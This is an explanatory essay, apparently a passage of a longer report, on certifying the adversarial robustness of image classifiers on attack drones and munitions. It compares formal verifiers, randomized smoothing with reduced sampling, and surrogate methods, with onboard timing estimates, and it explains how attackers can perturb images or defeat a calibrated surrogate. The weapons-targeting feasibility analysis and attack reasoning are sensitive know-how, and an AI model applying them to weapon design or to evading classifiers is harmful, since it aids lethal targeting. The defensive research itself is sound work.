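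Formal verifiers suit a test site even better in some respects. They check whether the label holds everywhere within a given radius, which is what an acceptance criterion requires. Brau and colleagues note that finding the largest such radius would require running the verifier repeatedly, halving the range of possible values each time. The proof has no built-in failure rate. It also applies to the ordinary network, so the drone needs only one pass per image and no vote.

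The drawback is the time a proof takes. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given image, but some units may be on for one image within the radius and off for another. A complete verifier, one that always reaches a verdict, may have to consider both cases for each of these units, and thirty of them allow more than a billion combinations. This is why the problem is NP-complete. One set of test problems in the field's annual competition illustrates this with ReLU networks built from logic formulas, in which a counterexample exists only if the formula has a solution.

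Modern tools usually avoid checking every combination by first computing a relaxed bound, which covers both states of every undecided unit at once but overestimates how far the scores can move. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, they split one unit into its two cases and repeat the process for each. A relaxed verifier stops after the first bound. It takes less computation but is still too slow for real-time use, and in many cases it can't determine whether the property holds.

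The most recent run times come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on a cloud server with a data-centre graphics card, the most popular server type in the 2025 contest. The times below exclude the tool's startup time of a few seconds.

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Time per proof |
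|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | mostly 1–3 s |
| Photographs of 64 by 64 pixels (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | mostly 20–40 s |
| Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9–26 s for 15 cases, about 18 minutes for 3 |
| Small vision transformers, 32 by 32 pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | about 1–60 s |
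| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | no proofs |

Verifying even the collision network, which has only 300 neurons and doesn't process camera images, usually takes the server more than a second, or over 30 video frames. The graphics processor in an Orin NX, a small onboard computer, has very roughly a fifteenth of the server card's speed in the 32-bit arithmetic that the verifier uses. A 30-second TinyImageNet proof would therefore take seven or eight minutes on board, if it fitted in memory at all.

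These times overstate the average for a full test set, because the researchers who proposed the TinyImageNet and transformer problems first removed the images that a simpler method could prove. Results from SuperSimple, a relaxed verifier, illustrate the difference. It proved none of the remaining TinyImageNet cases, but it proved 120 cases on a malware classifier, where the winner proved 121. It was still slow on the collision networks, where its proofs took 6 to 10 seconds on a server without a graphics card.

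A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases in about a second each, which seems to contradict the evidence above. The winner proved 123. But the proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that a faulty verifier may therefore go undetected on these problems. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect. Its speed on transformers needs checking on problems with known answers before anyone relies on it, and a second per image would still be too slow for video.

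The traffic-sign result should worry designers of low-power systems because binary networks, which store most of their weights as plus or minus one, suit devices with little power or memory. The winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any case robust.

The trend is encouraging for testing. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual neurons). VGG-16 has millions of activations, and its 18 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, which probably explains the gap between nine seconds and 18 minutes. The competition's runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved one more TinyImageNet case than the winner.

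Verifiers can also prove properties that a classifier's certificate doesn't cover. The winning verifier proved 66 of 72 cases for a cut-down YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each proof shows that the detector still finds the object with at least one box, whatever an attacker does within the radius. For a set of indoor robot classifiers, the verifier proved 93 of 100 cases against camera movements, although these were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

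Verification can run out of time even at a test site. A larger experiment used α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 small images for each. On 2,994 of the 60,000 images, it reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds, and those images alone took more than 830 hours of computing. On one network, 14% of the images ran out of time. Testers have to count such images as uncertified, so they would report a certified accuracy of 60% for that network when the true figure could be almost 75%. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can establish the guarantee with a reasonable amount of computing.

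### What defence policy asks for

Defence policy already places this kind of work before deployment. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. If the system later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. This sequence fits the workflow of Seferis and colleagues well. But the directive sets no certified radius and requires no mathematical certificate, whether from a test site or the weapon's own computer.

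The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems advises test teams and also contains no such requirement. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing and assurance of robustness throughout a system's life, including through the alliance's "certification procedures", where certification means official approval rather than a proof about a classifier.

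The research agency DARPA has funded work on both attack and defence. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, paid for theory, new defences and a shared test bed for trying them against attacks. The newer SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems. Neither programme sets rules for the weapons the armed forces buy. American defence money also supports formal verification, and Ladner and colleagues list grants from the Air Force and DARPA.

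A certificate could still help a programme meet the directive's requirement on adaptive adversaries, because it covers every attack within its radius, while a red team can report only on the attacks it tried. But adversaries can also use paint, netting and printed patches, most of which change an image by far more than any certified radius in use today. A programme would therefore need physical trials as well, and certified accuracy would be only one of the results in its test report.

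### The main objection

The model in the field may not be the one that testers certified. Engineers often convert a network to 8-bit numbers to make it fast enough for a drone, and they may update it after the test. The camera will also capture images that were not in the test sample. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as the ability to establish robustness at a given input by a computation on the deployed model, so a certificate for another version of the network or another image does not meet that definition. Differences in arithmetic can matter even when the network stays the same. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a decision boundary may stop being one when different software runs the same network.

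## The case for sampling on board with far fewer passes

A certificate computed in flight applies to the network the drone is carrying and the image its camera has just taken, which removes the main weakness of certificates from a test site. The standard procedure uses 100,000 passes and is far too slow to run on board, but several researchers argue that this number is a convention and that most decisions need only a few hundred or a few thousand. In *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, Seferis, Burton and Kollias (2023) found that the average certified radius shrinks surprisingly little when the number of passes falls by a factor of 100 or more, and suggested that real-time certification might be possible under suitable conditions.

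Researchers already use very different numbers of passes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, drew 100,000 noisy copies of each small CIFAR-10 image but only 10,000 of each ImageNet photograph, for which their networks were much slower. *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths sequences by deleting random parts of them, uses 1,000 passes to predict a label and about 4,000 to certify it.

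### How much radius is lost

The gap between the observed share of votes and its lower bound, L, shrinks with the square root of the number of passes. A tenth of the passes therefore makes the gap about three times as wide, not ten times. Seferis and colleagues worked out what the wider gap does to the radius and arrived at a simple approximation for n passes:

share of the full radius that remains ≈ 1 − 1.64 × z / √n

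The full radius is what an unlimited number of passes would certify. At the usual error rate of α = 0.001, z is 3.29, and the formula gives 98% of the full radius for 100,000 passes, 95% for 10,000, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100. The noise level σ cancels out, and so does the probability of the top class, as long as it is high but not too close to 1.

The formula breaks down when the vote is nearly unanimous. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives the following radii for different shares of the vote:

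| Share of votes for the top class | 100 passes | 1,000 passes | 100,000 passes | Loss from 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.39σ | 0.70σ | 0.83σ | 15% |
| 90% | 0.76σ | 1.11σ | 1.26σ | 12% |
| 99% | 1.35σ | 1.98σ | 2.29σ | 14% |
| 100% | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.81σ | 35% |

Using fewer passes reduces the certified radius most for the most robust images, and these are common. Seferis and colleagues plotted the top-class probabilities for several smoothed classifiers and found that most were close to 1.

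The paper's measurements fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, going from 10,000 passes to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, depending on σ. On ImageNet it reduced the radius by 18% to 30%, where the formula predicts 12%. With σ = 0.5, the average ImageNet radius was 0.73 with 10,000 passes, 0.60 with 1,000 and 0.33 with 100. The paper's headline figure is a loss of about 20% for one or two orders of magnitude fewer passes. That figure is reasonable for a procedure that cuts the number of passes to 1,000, but cutting it to 100 loses about half of the radius.

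A device can also use the formula to save passes. After a small number of votes, it can estimate the radius it would get from many more and stop if even that would be too small.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, found that using fewer passes shrinks the certified radius by a similar amount in much larger models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. A second model sorted the answers into harmful and harmless so that they could be counted as votes. With 100 passes, the average radius was about 60% of what 1,000 passes gave and half of what 10,000 gave. They also propose smoothing for models that control service robots, with each possible command as a class. On four data-centre graphics cards, 50 passes took 1.6 seconds, about as long as one, because the cards processed them together. A hundred passes took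 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. A small onboard computer can process far fewer passes at once.

### Measuring a radius or checking one

Most of the 100,000 passes go into measuring the radius as precisely as possible. Input-specific sampling, a method from 2022, uses fewer by choosing the number of passes separately for each image. It first runs 1,000 passes to roughly estimate the top class's probability, then looks up the smallest number that should keep the radius within a chosen distance of what 100,000 would give. Images with nearly unanimous votes get the most passes, since extra votes add most to their radii. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the average fell to about 33,000 passes with a permitted loss of radius of 0.05, and to about 22,000 with a permitted loss of 0.10.

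That reduction would help a test site, but an Orin NX with half its capacity free would still need 26 seconds or more per image. Voráček shows that better statistical methods can't shorten this much. His most efficient method needed about 21,000 passes on average to estimate the top class's probability to within 0.03, and about 200,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

Checking whether the radius reaches one fixed value is much easier. A radius of r requires a top-class probability of at least Φ(r/σ), which is 84.1% when r equals σ. If the true probability is 99%, a short run of votes is enough to show that it exceeds 84.1%, without estimating it precisely. If the true probability is 30%, an even shorter run shows that the image will fail. Only images with probabilities close to the threshold need many votes.

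### Sampling in stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, turned this into a procedure with a fixed series of stages. In their example, for a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, the procedure uses a small batch to guess the top class, then runs 1,000 passes. It certifies the radius if that class gets at least 880 votes and stops without certifying if it gets fewer than 795. Anything in between goes on to a fresh batch of 10,000, where the thresholds are 8,538 and 8,270. Images that are still undecided go on to a last batch of 125,000.

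Each stage adds a chance of issuing a false certificate, so the procedure divides the permitted error rate equally among the stages. Each stage is therefore slightly stricter than a single test would be, and the last stage needs somewhat more than 100,000 passes to compensate.

The paper's best-known result is a 55-fold reduction in passes for an ensemble of ten networks at the smallest radius tested, but a drone is more likely to carry a single network. For one network on CIFAR-10, with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 passes, the reduction was up to 34-fold at a radius of 0.25 and only five- or sixfold at 0.75. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 is three times σ, so the top class needs a probability of 99.87%, which 1,000 passes cannot establish even if they all agree.

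The 34-fold reduction brings the average to about 2,950 passes per image. The first stage settled 85% of the images, the second 11% and the third 3%. The 1.8% that reached the last stage used almost three-quarters of all the passes. A drone could therefore skip the last two stages and treat the undecided images as uncertified. It would still settle about 96% of images, using roughly 350 passes on average and at most 1,200.

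### Stopping after any vote

Sampling in fixed stages wastes passes, because an image that 150 votes could have settled has to go through all 1,000 of the second stage. Recomputing the bound after every vote would let the device stop as soon as the answer is clear, but ordinary confidence bounds are unreliable when used this way. Each check has up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and over thousands of checks these chances add up. Voráček solves the problem with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold for every number of votes at once, so the device can stop after any vote.

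His first version relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. It computes a new bound only after 1, 2, 4, 8 votes and so on. The first of these checks may use half of the permitted error rate, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the kth 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares never add up to more than the whole. Because the number of votes doubles between checks, a run of 1,024 votes involves only 11 checks, and even the last one gets a workable share of the error rate. In his experiments, Voráček checked more often, each time the number of votes had grown by 10%.

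The second version treats the votes as a gambling game. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if the top class's probability were p. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each vote, spreads all of it over the two outcomes, using the share of votes so far as a guide. If the gambler puts a fraction q on the top class, a vote for that class multiplies the money by q/p and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Nobody can expect to gain in a fair game, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 times the starting money is at most 1 in 1,000. So if the gambler reaches 1,000, the odds were almost certainly wrong and the procedure can rule out p. In principle, every possible p needs a separate game, but the bets don't depend on p, so one record of them is enough. A quick search then finds the range of values that remain.

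Suppose r equals σ, so the threshold is 84.1%. A fixed test needs at least 40 votes, all for the same class, to certify the radius. The betting method needs 55 because it allows stopping at any time. It takes about 200 votes if the true probability is ten percentage points above the threshold, and about 32,000 if it is only one point above.

Voráček compared both versions with staged sampling on CIFAR-10, using σ = 1. He trained the network a second time and repeated the experiment. Each cell gives the average number of passes for the first training run, then the second.

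| Radius to check | Staged sampling | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 / 4,150 | 635 / 2,665 | 531 / 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 / 2,266 | 2,557 / 1,674 | 2,169 / 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 / 4,760 | 2,670 / 3,717 | 2,130 / 3,932 |

Both versions needed fewer passes than staged sampling in every case, by up to a factor of almost four. But retraining can change the number of passes just as much. At a radius of 0.5, the same kind of network needed four times as many after the second training run, presumably because more images fell close to the threshold. A designer therefore has to measure the pass count on the network that will be deployed rather than take it from a paper.

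If the counts for a radius of 0.5 carried over to ResNet-50, the betting method would take between 0.6 and 2.6 seconds on an Orin NX with half its capacity free. A munition sprinting at 185 km/h covers 32 to 135 metres in that time, so if it locked on at one kilometre, it would still have most of the distance left. A Skynode S would need between 9 and 37 seconds, and a small attack drone at 100 km/h covers the whole kilometre in 36 seconds. These times are averages on an easy ten-class task. An individual image can take far longer, so the device needs a cut-off after which it treats the image as uncertified.

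### The cost of each pass

Running fewer passes helps little if each pass is slow, as it is in some of the most accurate smoothed classifiers. In denoised smoothing, the base classifier consists of two networks. The first removes the noise from the image, and the second, an ordinary classifier that needs no training on noisy images, labels the result.

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn by removing noise from pictures. To generate a picture, the model runs hundreds of times, removing a little noise each time. Carlini and colleagues ran it just once per noisy copy and used its estimate of the clean image. This was much faster than running the full sequence, and they found it was also more accurate, probably because each further step adds new random detail and so loses information about the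 original.

This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. At radius 3.0 the advantage was only one percentage point, 13% against 12%.

The drawback is that the models are large. The ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, together more than 30 times as many as ResNet-50, which has about 26 million. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, at a batch size of 32. The 10,000 passes would take nearly eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch (about 47 milliseconds per pass), or more than four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy. The first reading is more likely, because a related method that does more work per copy takes 52 minutes for 10,000 copies on a similar card.

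An Orin NX runs 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a twentieth of an A100's speed, so even on the favourable reading one pass would take about a second. The 100-pass vote, which gives no certificate, would take more than a minute and a half. The two networks would also fill 1.7 gigabytes of memory at that precision. These figures rule out Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet model for any weapon in flight, whatever the method for saving passes.

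Some later work makes each pass even slower. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) keeps the same denoiser and classifier but denoises each copy in 20 steps. *Consistency Purification* (2024) denoises in one step but still needs two networks, a classifier and a consistency model. Consistency models are related to diffusion models and turn an image at any noise level directly into a clean one.

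Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, removed the separate denoiser. A classifier can work from a description of the image that stays the same when noise is added, so it doesn't need a clean picture. The researchers trained a single network on pairs of noisy versions of the same photograph, one slightly noisier than the other. The network learned to produce the same internal description for both versions and different descriptions for different photographs. They then trained it to turn the description into a label. The finished network classifies a noisy copy in one pass.

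Lei and colleagues' method cut the computation needed for inference on ImageNet by an average factor of 85 compared with Carlini and colleagues' method. Certified accuracy rose by 5.3% on average across all radii, and by up to 11.6% at the larger ones. Lei and colleagues report that their method needs about as much computation as classical smoothed networks such as Cohen and colleagues'. The diffusion approach's accuracy therefore no longer requires a model of its size, at least after training. This matters more for a drone than any of the statistical savings, because the same gain applies to the 100-pass vote.

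*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, less than 2% of the size of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet denoiser. But its method certifies that a network's internal description of an image stays similar under attack, which is different from guaranteeing that the label stays the same.

A designer can also use the same computing time to improve each vote rather than add more votes. In a calculation by Horváth and colleagues for an image near a decision boundary, averaging the outputs of 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. Fifty networks are too many for a munition, but small ensembles get most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, three small networks certified a larger average radius than one large network, with 47% as many parameters in total.

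### Low-precision chips and the cost of noise

The fastest onboard chips work in 8-bit whole numbers, while most smoothing research uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Smoothing can still certify the exact 8-bit network that runs on the drone, because any network can serve as the base classifier. The proof also holds if the noisy image is rounded to 8 bits and values that are too bright or too dark are clipped, because both steps happen after the noise is added and so count as part of the base classifier.

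Accuracy can still suffer. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 brightness steps and pushes even a mid-grey pixel outside the normal range in about a third of the copies. The network has to be trained on images with the same rounding and clipping.

Haowen Lin, Jian Lou and colleagues went further in *Integer-Arithmetic-Only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), moving the whole procedure, including the noise, to integers, with a new proof of the ℓ2 guarantee. Their method ran four to five times faster than floating-point smoothing on ordinary processors and mobile devices, with similar accuracy. The onboard speeds used here already assume 8-bit arithmetic, so this gain doesn't add to them, but it does show that a certified model can make use of them.

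Generating the noise also takes computing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 random numbers for each pass, or 150 million for 1,000 passes. This hardly matters on a graphics processor, because even at 50 operations per number, the noise would add only about 0.1% to the eight billion operations of a ResNet-50 pass. It matters more for accelerators such as the Hailo-8, which may depend on a separate small processor for the random numbers. At full speed, the Hailo-8 would need more than 200 million a second. If one core of the small processor can produce 50 million a second, which is plausible, the noise alone would occupy four cores. The much slower Skynode S would need only about a third of one core.

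Storing the noise in advance would avoid most of this. A thousand noise patterns take up about 150 megabytes in 8-bit form, and adding one to an image takes little computation. Each certificate would keep its error rate as long as the image was independent of the stored patterns. However, an enemy who recovered the patterns from a crashed drone could use them to design camouflage, so every drone would need its own set, replaced often.

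### Whether one modest radius is enough

Critics can fairly object that fewer passes lower certified accuracy and make the device abstain more often. Seferis and colleagues estimate that the average loss of certified accuracy for n passes is at most about z/√n, or 10 percentage points with 1,000 passes and 33 with 100. The losses they measured were smaller, but the images that lose certification may be ones the smoothed classifier handles correctly.

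The reply is that a mission may need only a yes or no at one radius, which the designers fix in advance. They can then choose the noise level to suit. For a radius of 0.5, with the plain ImageNet accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks:

| Noise level σ | Probability the top class needs | Fewest votes that can certify it | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 301 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 40 | 57% |
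| 1.0 | 69.1% | 19 | 44% |

Adding more noise reduces the computation the check needs, but the classifier makes more mistakes. For most weapons, those mistakes probably outweigh the reduction in computation beyond σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, an Orin NX with half its capacity free could run the minimum of 40 votes in about 50 milliseconds, plus the passes needed to guess the class. Images without a unanimous vote would take longer.

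A positive result at radius 0.5 would be useful because someone may have tampered with the image the drone receives. If the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within 0.5 of that image, and the tampering was smaller than 0.5, then the untouched image has that label too. This rules out the possibility that an attack smaller than 0.5 changed the classifier's decision, which the 100-pass vote alone can't do.

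A failed check is harder to interpret, because the label may still be correct. Suppose an image has a true radius of 0.8. An attacker limited to changes of 0.4 can't alter its label, but in the worst case can reduce the remaining radius to 0.4, and the check then fails. An enemy can therefore make the drone hold back with a smaller change than a misclassification would require, as with abstentions in the 100-pass vote.

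It is also unclear who would choose 0.5. Research papers commonly use it as a point of comparison, but it does not come from any study of what an enemy can do to a drone's camera image.

Some researchers think that saving passes is the wrong approach. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) argues that smoothing can't get down to an acceptable number of passes, although the procedure it aims to replace uses only 2,000, with 50 to find the label and 1,950 to certify it. The paper studies insertions into sequences, not images, so its numbers don't transfer directly. Park and colleagues object that methods that save passes reduce the average computation but still have to run the network on noisy inputs for every decision. Their objection holds for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. Half of an Orin NX can run 28 passes of ResNet-50 per frame, and with σ = 0.5 even a unanimous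 vote of 28 certifies a radius of only about 0.39.

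## The case for replacing the repeated passes with one estimate

Three papers since 2024 try to eliminate the repeated passes during flight. A smoothing certificate depends on one number, the probability p that the base classifier picks its top class under noise, and the votes from those passes are only a way to estimate it. If a surrogate, meaning a trained network or a formula, could supply p directly, a drone could compute a radius for far more of its video frames.

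The radius formula needs a value that is very probably below the true p. A count of random votes can provide one because its error follows a known distribution. A surrogate's error does not follow a known distribution, so its designers have to find another way to limit it.

### A network that predicts the votes

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate network to predict from a clean image how 100,000 votes would split. They ran the full vote on the CIFAR-10 training images, which took 180 to 190 hours, then trained the surrogate on the results in 15 to 70 minutes. To certify a new image, the method takes a 100-pass vote to find the class and runs the surrogate once. It multiplies the predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into the Clopper-Pearson formula as if it were a real count. If the surrogate and the vote disagree on the class, the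 method abstains.

Replacing the repeated passes with a surrogate's single estimate cut certification time from 11.5 seconds to about 20 milliseconds. The results look much like those of full sampling. With σ = 0.5, sampling certified 42.7% of test images at radius 0.5 and the smallest surrogate certified 43.1%. At radius 1.0, the figures were 21.9% and 22.1%.

However, it is a warning sign when a surrogate certifies more images than sampling with 100,000 real votes. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the two radii image by image and found that the surrogate's was larger on 19% to 23% of the test set, by 27% to 37% on average. They point out that a sampled radius is an underestimate, so a larger one is not necessarily false. But sampling with 100,000 votes typically underestimates the full radius by only about 2%, which can't account for an excess of 27%. The problem was worse in a comparison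 by Lin and colleagues, where the surrogate certified 30.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and real sampling certified 21.8%.

The Clopper-Pearson step doesn't protect against this. It allows for sampling error in a real vote, but here the vote share is predicted. Multiplying that share by a billion instead of 100,000 would shrink the safety margin to almost nothing without any extra passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates need a stronger mathematical framework. The label still comes from a real vote, so the method is no worse than the 100-pass vote for recognising objects. But the radius is a prediction, and on about a fifth of the images it is substantially too large, which is the dangerous direction.

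### RRISE and the calibrated offset

Park and colleagues designed RRISE to supply the missing bound. Their surrogate is a copy of the base classifier with only the last layer retrained, again on stored vote shares, this time from 10,000 passes per training image. They also changed the training objective to cross-entropy, which lets random errors in the stored votes cancel when they are in opposite directions. Such errors don't cancel under Bhardwaj and colleagues' objective because it responds to them unevenly.

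The more important addition is a calibration step that measures how far the surrogate overshoots. Testers take M images that the surrogate has not seen in training. For each one, they record q, the probability the surrogate gives to its own top class. They then run a real vote and compute a lower bound on the true probability of that class, with error rate β. The difference between q and this bound is the overshoot. They sort the M overshoots from smallest to largest and choose the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. This value, or zero if it is negative, is the offset δ, and the drone subtracts it from every later prediction:

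radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(q − δ)

With 1,000 calibration images and γ = 0.049, for example, δ is the 952nd smallest overshoot. A new image from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its overshoot exceeds δ with a probability of at most γ. This is conformal prediction, a standard technique for turning past errors into a limit on future ones. Park and colleagues prove that

P(p ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ

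and that whenever q − δ is above one half, the surrogate's label is also the smoothed classifier's label, with the same probability. The drone therefore needs no vote at all, only one pass.

Park and colleagues compared the single estimate with ordinary smoothing from 10,000 passes on four sets of small images. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), certified accuracy at radius zero was 87.4% with the single estimate and 87.6% with ordinary smoothing. The corresponding figures were 70.3% and 70.9% on CIFAR-10, 33.9% and 34.8% on CIFAR-100, and 27.4% and 28.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The largest gap was 0.84 percentage points.

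RRISE runs 10,000 passes on each training image in advance, while the procedure it replaces runs 10,000 on each query, so the two break even after about as many queries as there are training images. That is 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or 165,000 to 425,000 against methods that stop sampling early. A camera at 30 frames a second would reach even the highest figure in six 40-minute flights. The comparison hardly matters for a drone, since passes are much easier to run on the ground than in flight. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' desktop card, preparing votes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take roughly 3,900 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 at $3 an hour. A programme would have to pay that again each time it changed the base classifier.

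### One certificate in four

The main comparison uses β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249, a total error rate of 25%. Park and colleagues allowed the sampling methods the same rate, so the comparison is fair, but work on smoothing normally uses 0.1%.

With sampling, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image, however unusual. RRISE limits the error rate only on average over all images, including those that get no certificate. If a drone certified half of its frames, a 25% error rate under RRISE would allow up to half of those certificates to be false.

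An appendix reports stricter settings. The table gives the offset at each total error rate and the largest radius the surrogate could certify with that offset at full confidence (q = 1).

| Images | σ | 25% error | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.00, no limit | 0.00, no limit | 0.07, radius 0.37 | 0.28, radius 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.02, radius 0.51 | 0.14, radius 0.27 | 0.22, radius 0.19 | 0.40, radius 0.06 |
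| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.16, radius 0.10 | 0.44, radius 0.02 | 0.57, no certificates | 0.76, no certificates |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10, radius 0.13 | 0.33, radius 0.04 | 0.45, radius 0.01 | 0.66, no certificates |

An offset of one half or more rules out every certificate, because q can't exceed 1. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% error rate, the surrogate can certify a radius of at most 0.06, whereas 10,000 unanimous votes would certify 0.83. Matching the usual 0.1% error rate would take at least 1,000 calibration images, and the offset would be even larger.

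The appendix also gives reason to doubt the 0.84-point figure. Certified accuracy at radius zero should fall as the offset rises, since fewer images keep a probability above one half, but in these tables it stays the same to two decimal places at every error rate. For CIFAR-100 it remains 33.91% even with offsets of 0.57 and 0.76, where the correct value is zero. The main comparison has the same problem where Park and colleagues applied their calibration to Bhardwaj and colleagues' type of surrogate: the offset on CIFAR-100 was 0.98, yet the table lists 17.76%. The column apparently records results from before the offset is subtracted, so it is poor evidence of how many certificates remain afterward.

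Other columns allow a partial correction. Park and colleagues report how many images have a corrected probability between 0.5 and 0.75, and how many of those the surrogate labels correctly. Where the offset is above 0.25, every certified image falls in this range. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% error rate, 65% of images fall in this range and the surrogate labels 84% of those correctly, so certified accuracy is about 55% instead of the stated 70%, with an average radius of 0.05. On CIFAR-100 at a 10% error rate, certified accuracy is about 24%, with an average radius of 0.01. Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset with good corrected results, with certified accuracy of about 85% at a 1% error rate and an average radius of 0.14.

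### Why an attacker can break the calibration

Calibration works only if the images in the field come from the same source as the calibration images. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest monitoring or recalibrating when conditions change. That may be enough for a warehouse robot whose camera copes with dust and poor light, but it isn't enough against an enemy, because the enemy chooses the images.

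Suppose an attacker slightly alters a frame before it reaches the drone. The drone has only the altered frame, so it computes its certificate on that. This is not a problem with sampling, because the drone draws fresh noise around whatever image it receives, and the bound on p holds for that image even if an attacker chose it.

RRISE's bound on p holds for images that resemble the calibration set, which an attacked image does not. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once on the image without noise, so an attacker can use its gradients to push q towards 1 for a wrong class. Because the offset doesn't change, the drone would then report a wrong label with a large radius, even if the smoothed classifier would have given the right label. The surrogate may be harder to fool than most networks because it reuses layers trained on noisy images, but Park and colleagues report no attacks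 on it, and the proof doesn't limit what an attack could do.

The guarantee therefore does not hold under attack, which is when a military user wants it. Adding attacked images to the calibration set would help only against the attacks the testers thought of, and adversarial training has the same weakness.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues replace the votes with a formula and train no second network. Their method treats the base classifier as two parts. The first turns the image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer, W, turns the features into one score per class. The method runs the network once and also computes J, a table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value. It then assumes that the features respond to noise in a straight line:

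φ(x + noise) ≈ φ(x) + J × noise

Under this assumption, Gaussian noise on the pixels produces Gaussian noise on the scores. Its mean μ is simply the scores of the clean image, Wφ(x), and its covariance is

Σ = σ² W J Jᵀ Wᵀ + terms for uncertainty about the weights in W

The next step, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. For K classes it has K parameters, and the method sets each of them to

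αₖ = (1 / Σₖₖ) × (1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ / K²) × the sum of e^−μ over all classes)

The method draws 100,000 lists of ten probabilities from this distribution and counts how often the top class has the highest probability. It then treats that count as a vote count and applies a Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula. Drawing a list takes far less computation than running a network.

Lin and colleagues timed the method on a Jetson Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer that ran everything on its main processor. The times are for one CIFAR-10 image. The last column converts the method's time into passes, using each device's speed in ordinary smoothing.

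| Device and network | Smoothing, 100,000 passes | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Speed-up | Passes possible in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× | about 3,100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× | about 3,600 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× | about 200 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× | about 375 |

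The speed-up depends on comparing the method with 100,000 passes. In the time the method takes, the Jetson could run more than 3,000 passes. By the approximation in Seferis and colleagues' work, these would certify about 90% of the full radius, with a real guarantee. The method is probably slow because computing J takes many runs backwards through the network. On ImageNet it needed 10.8 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. The saving is larger on the Raspberry Pi, mostly because it runs networks so slowly.

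### Does the formula describe the smoothed classifier?

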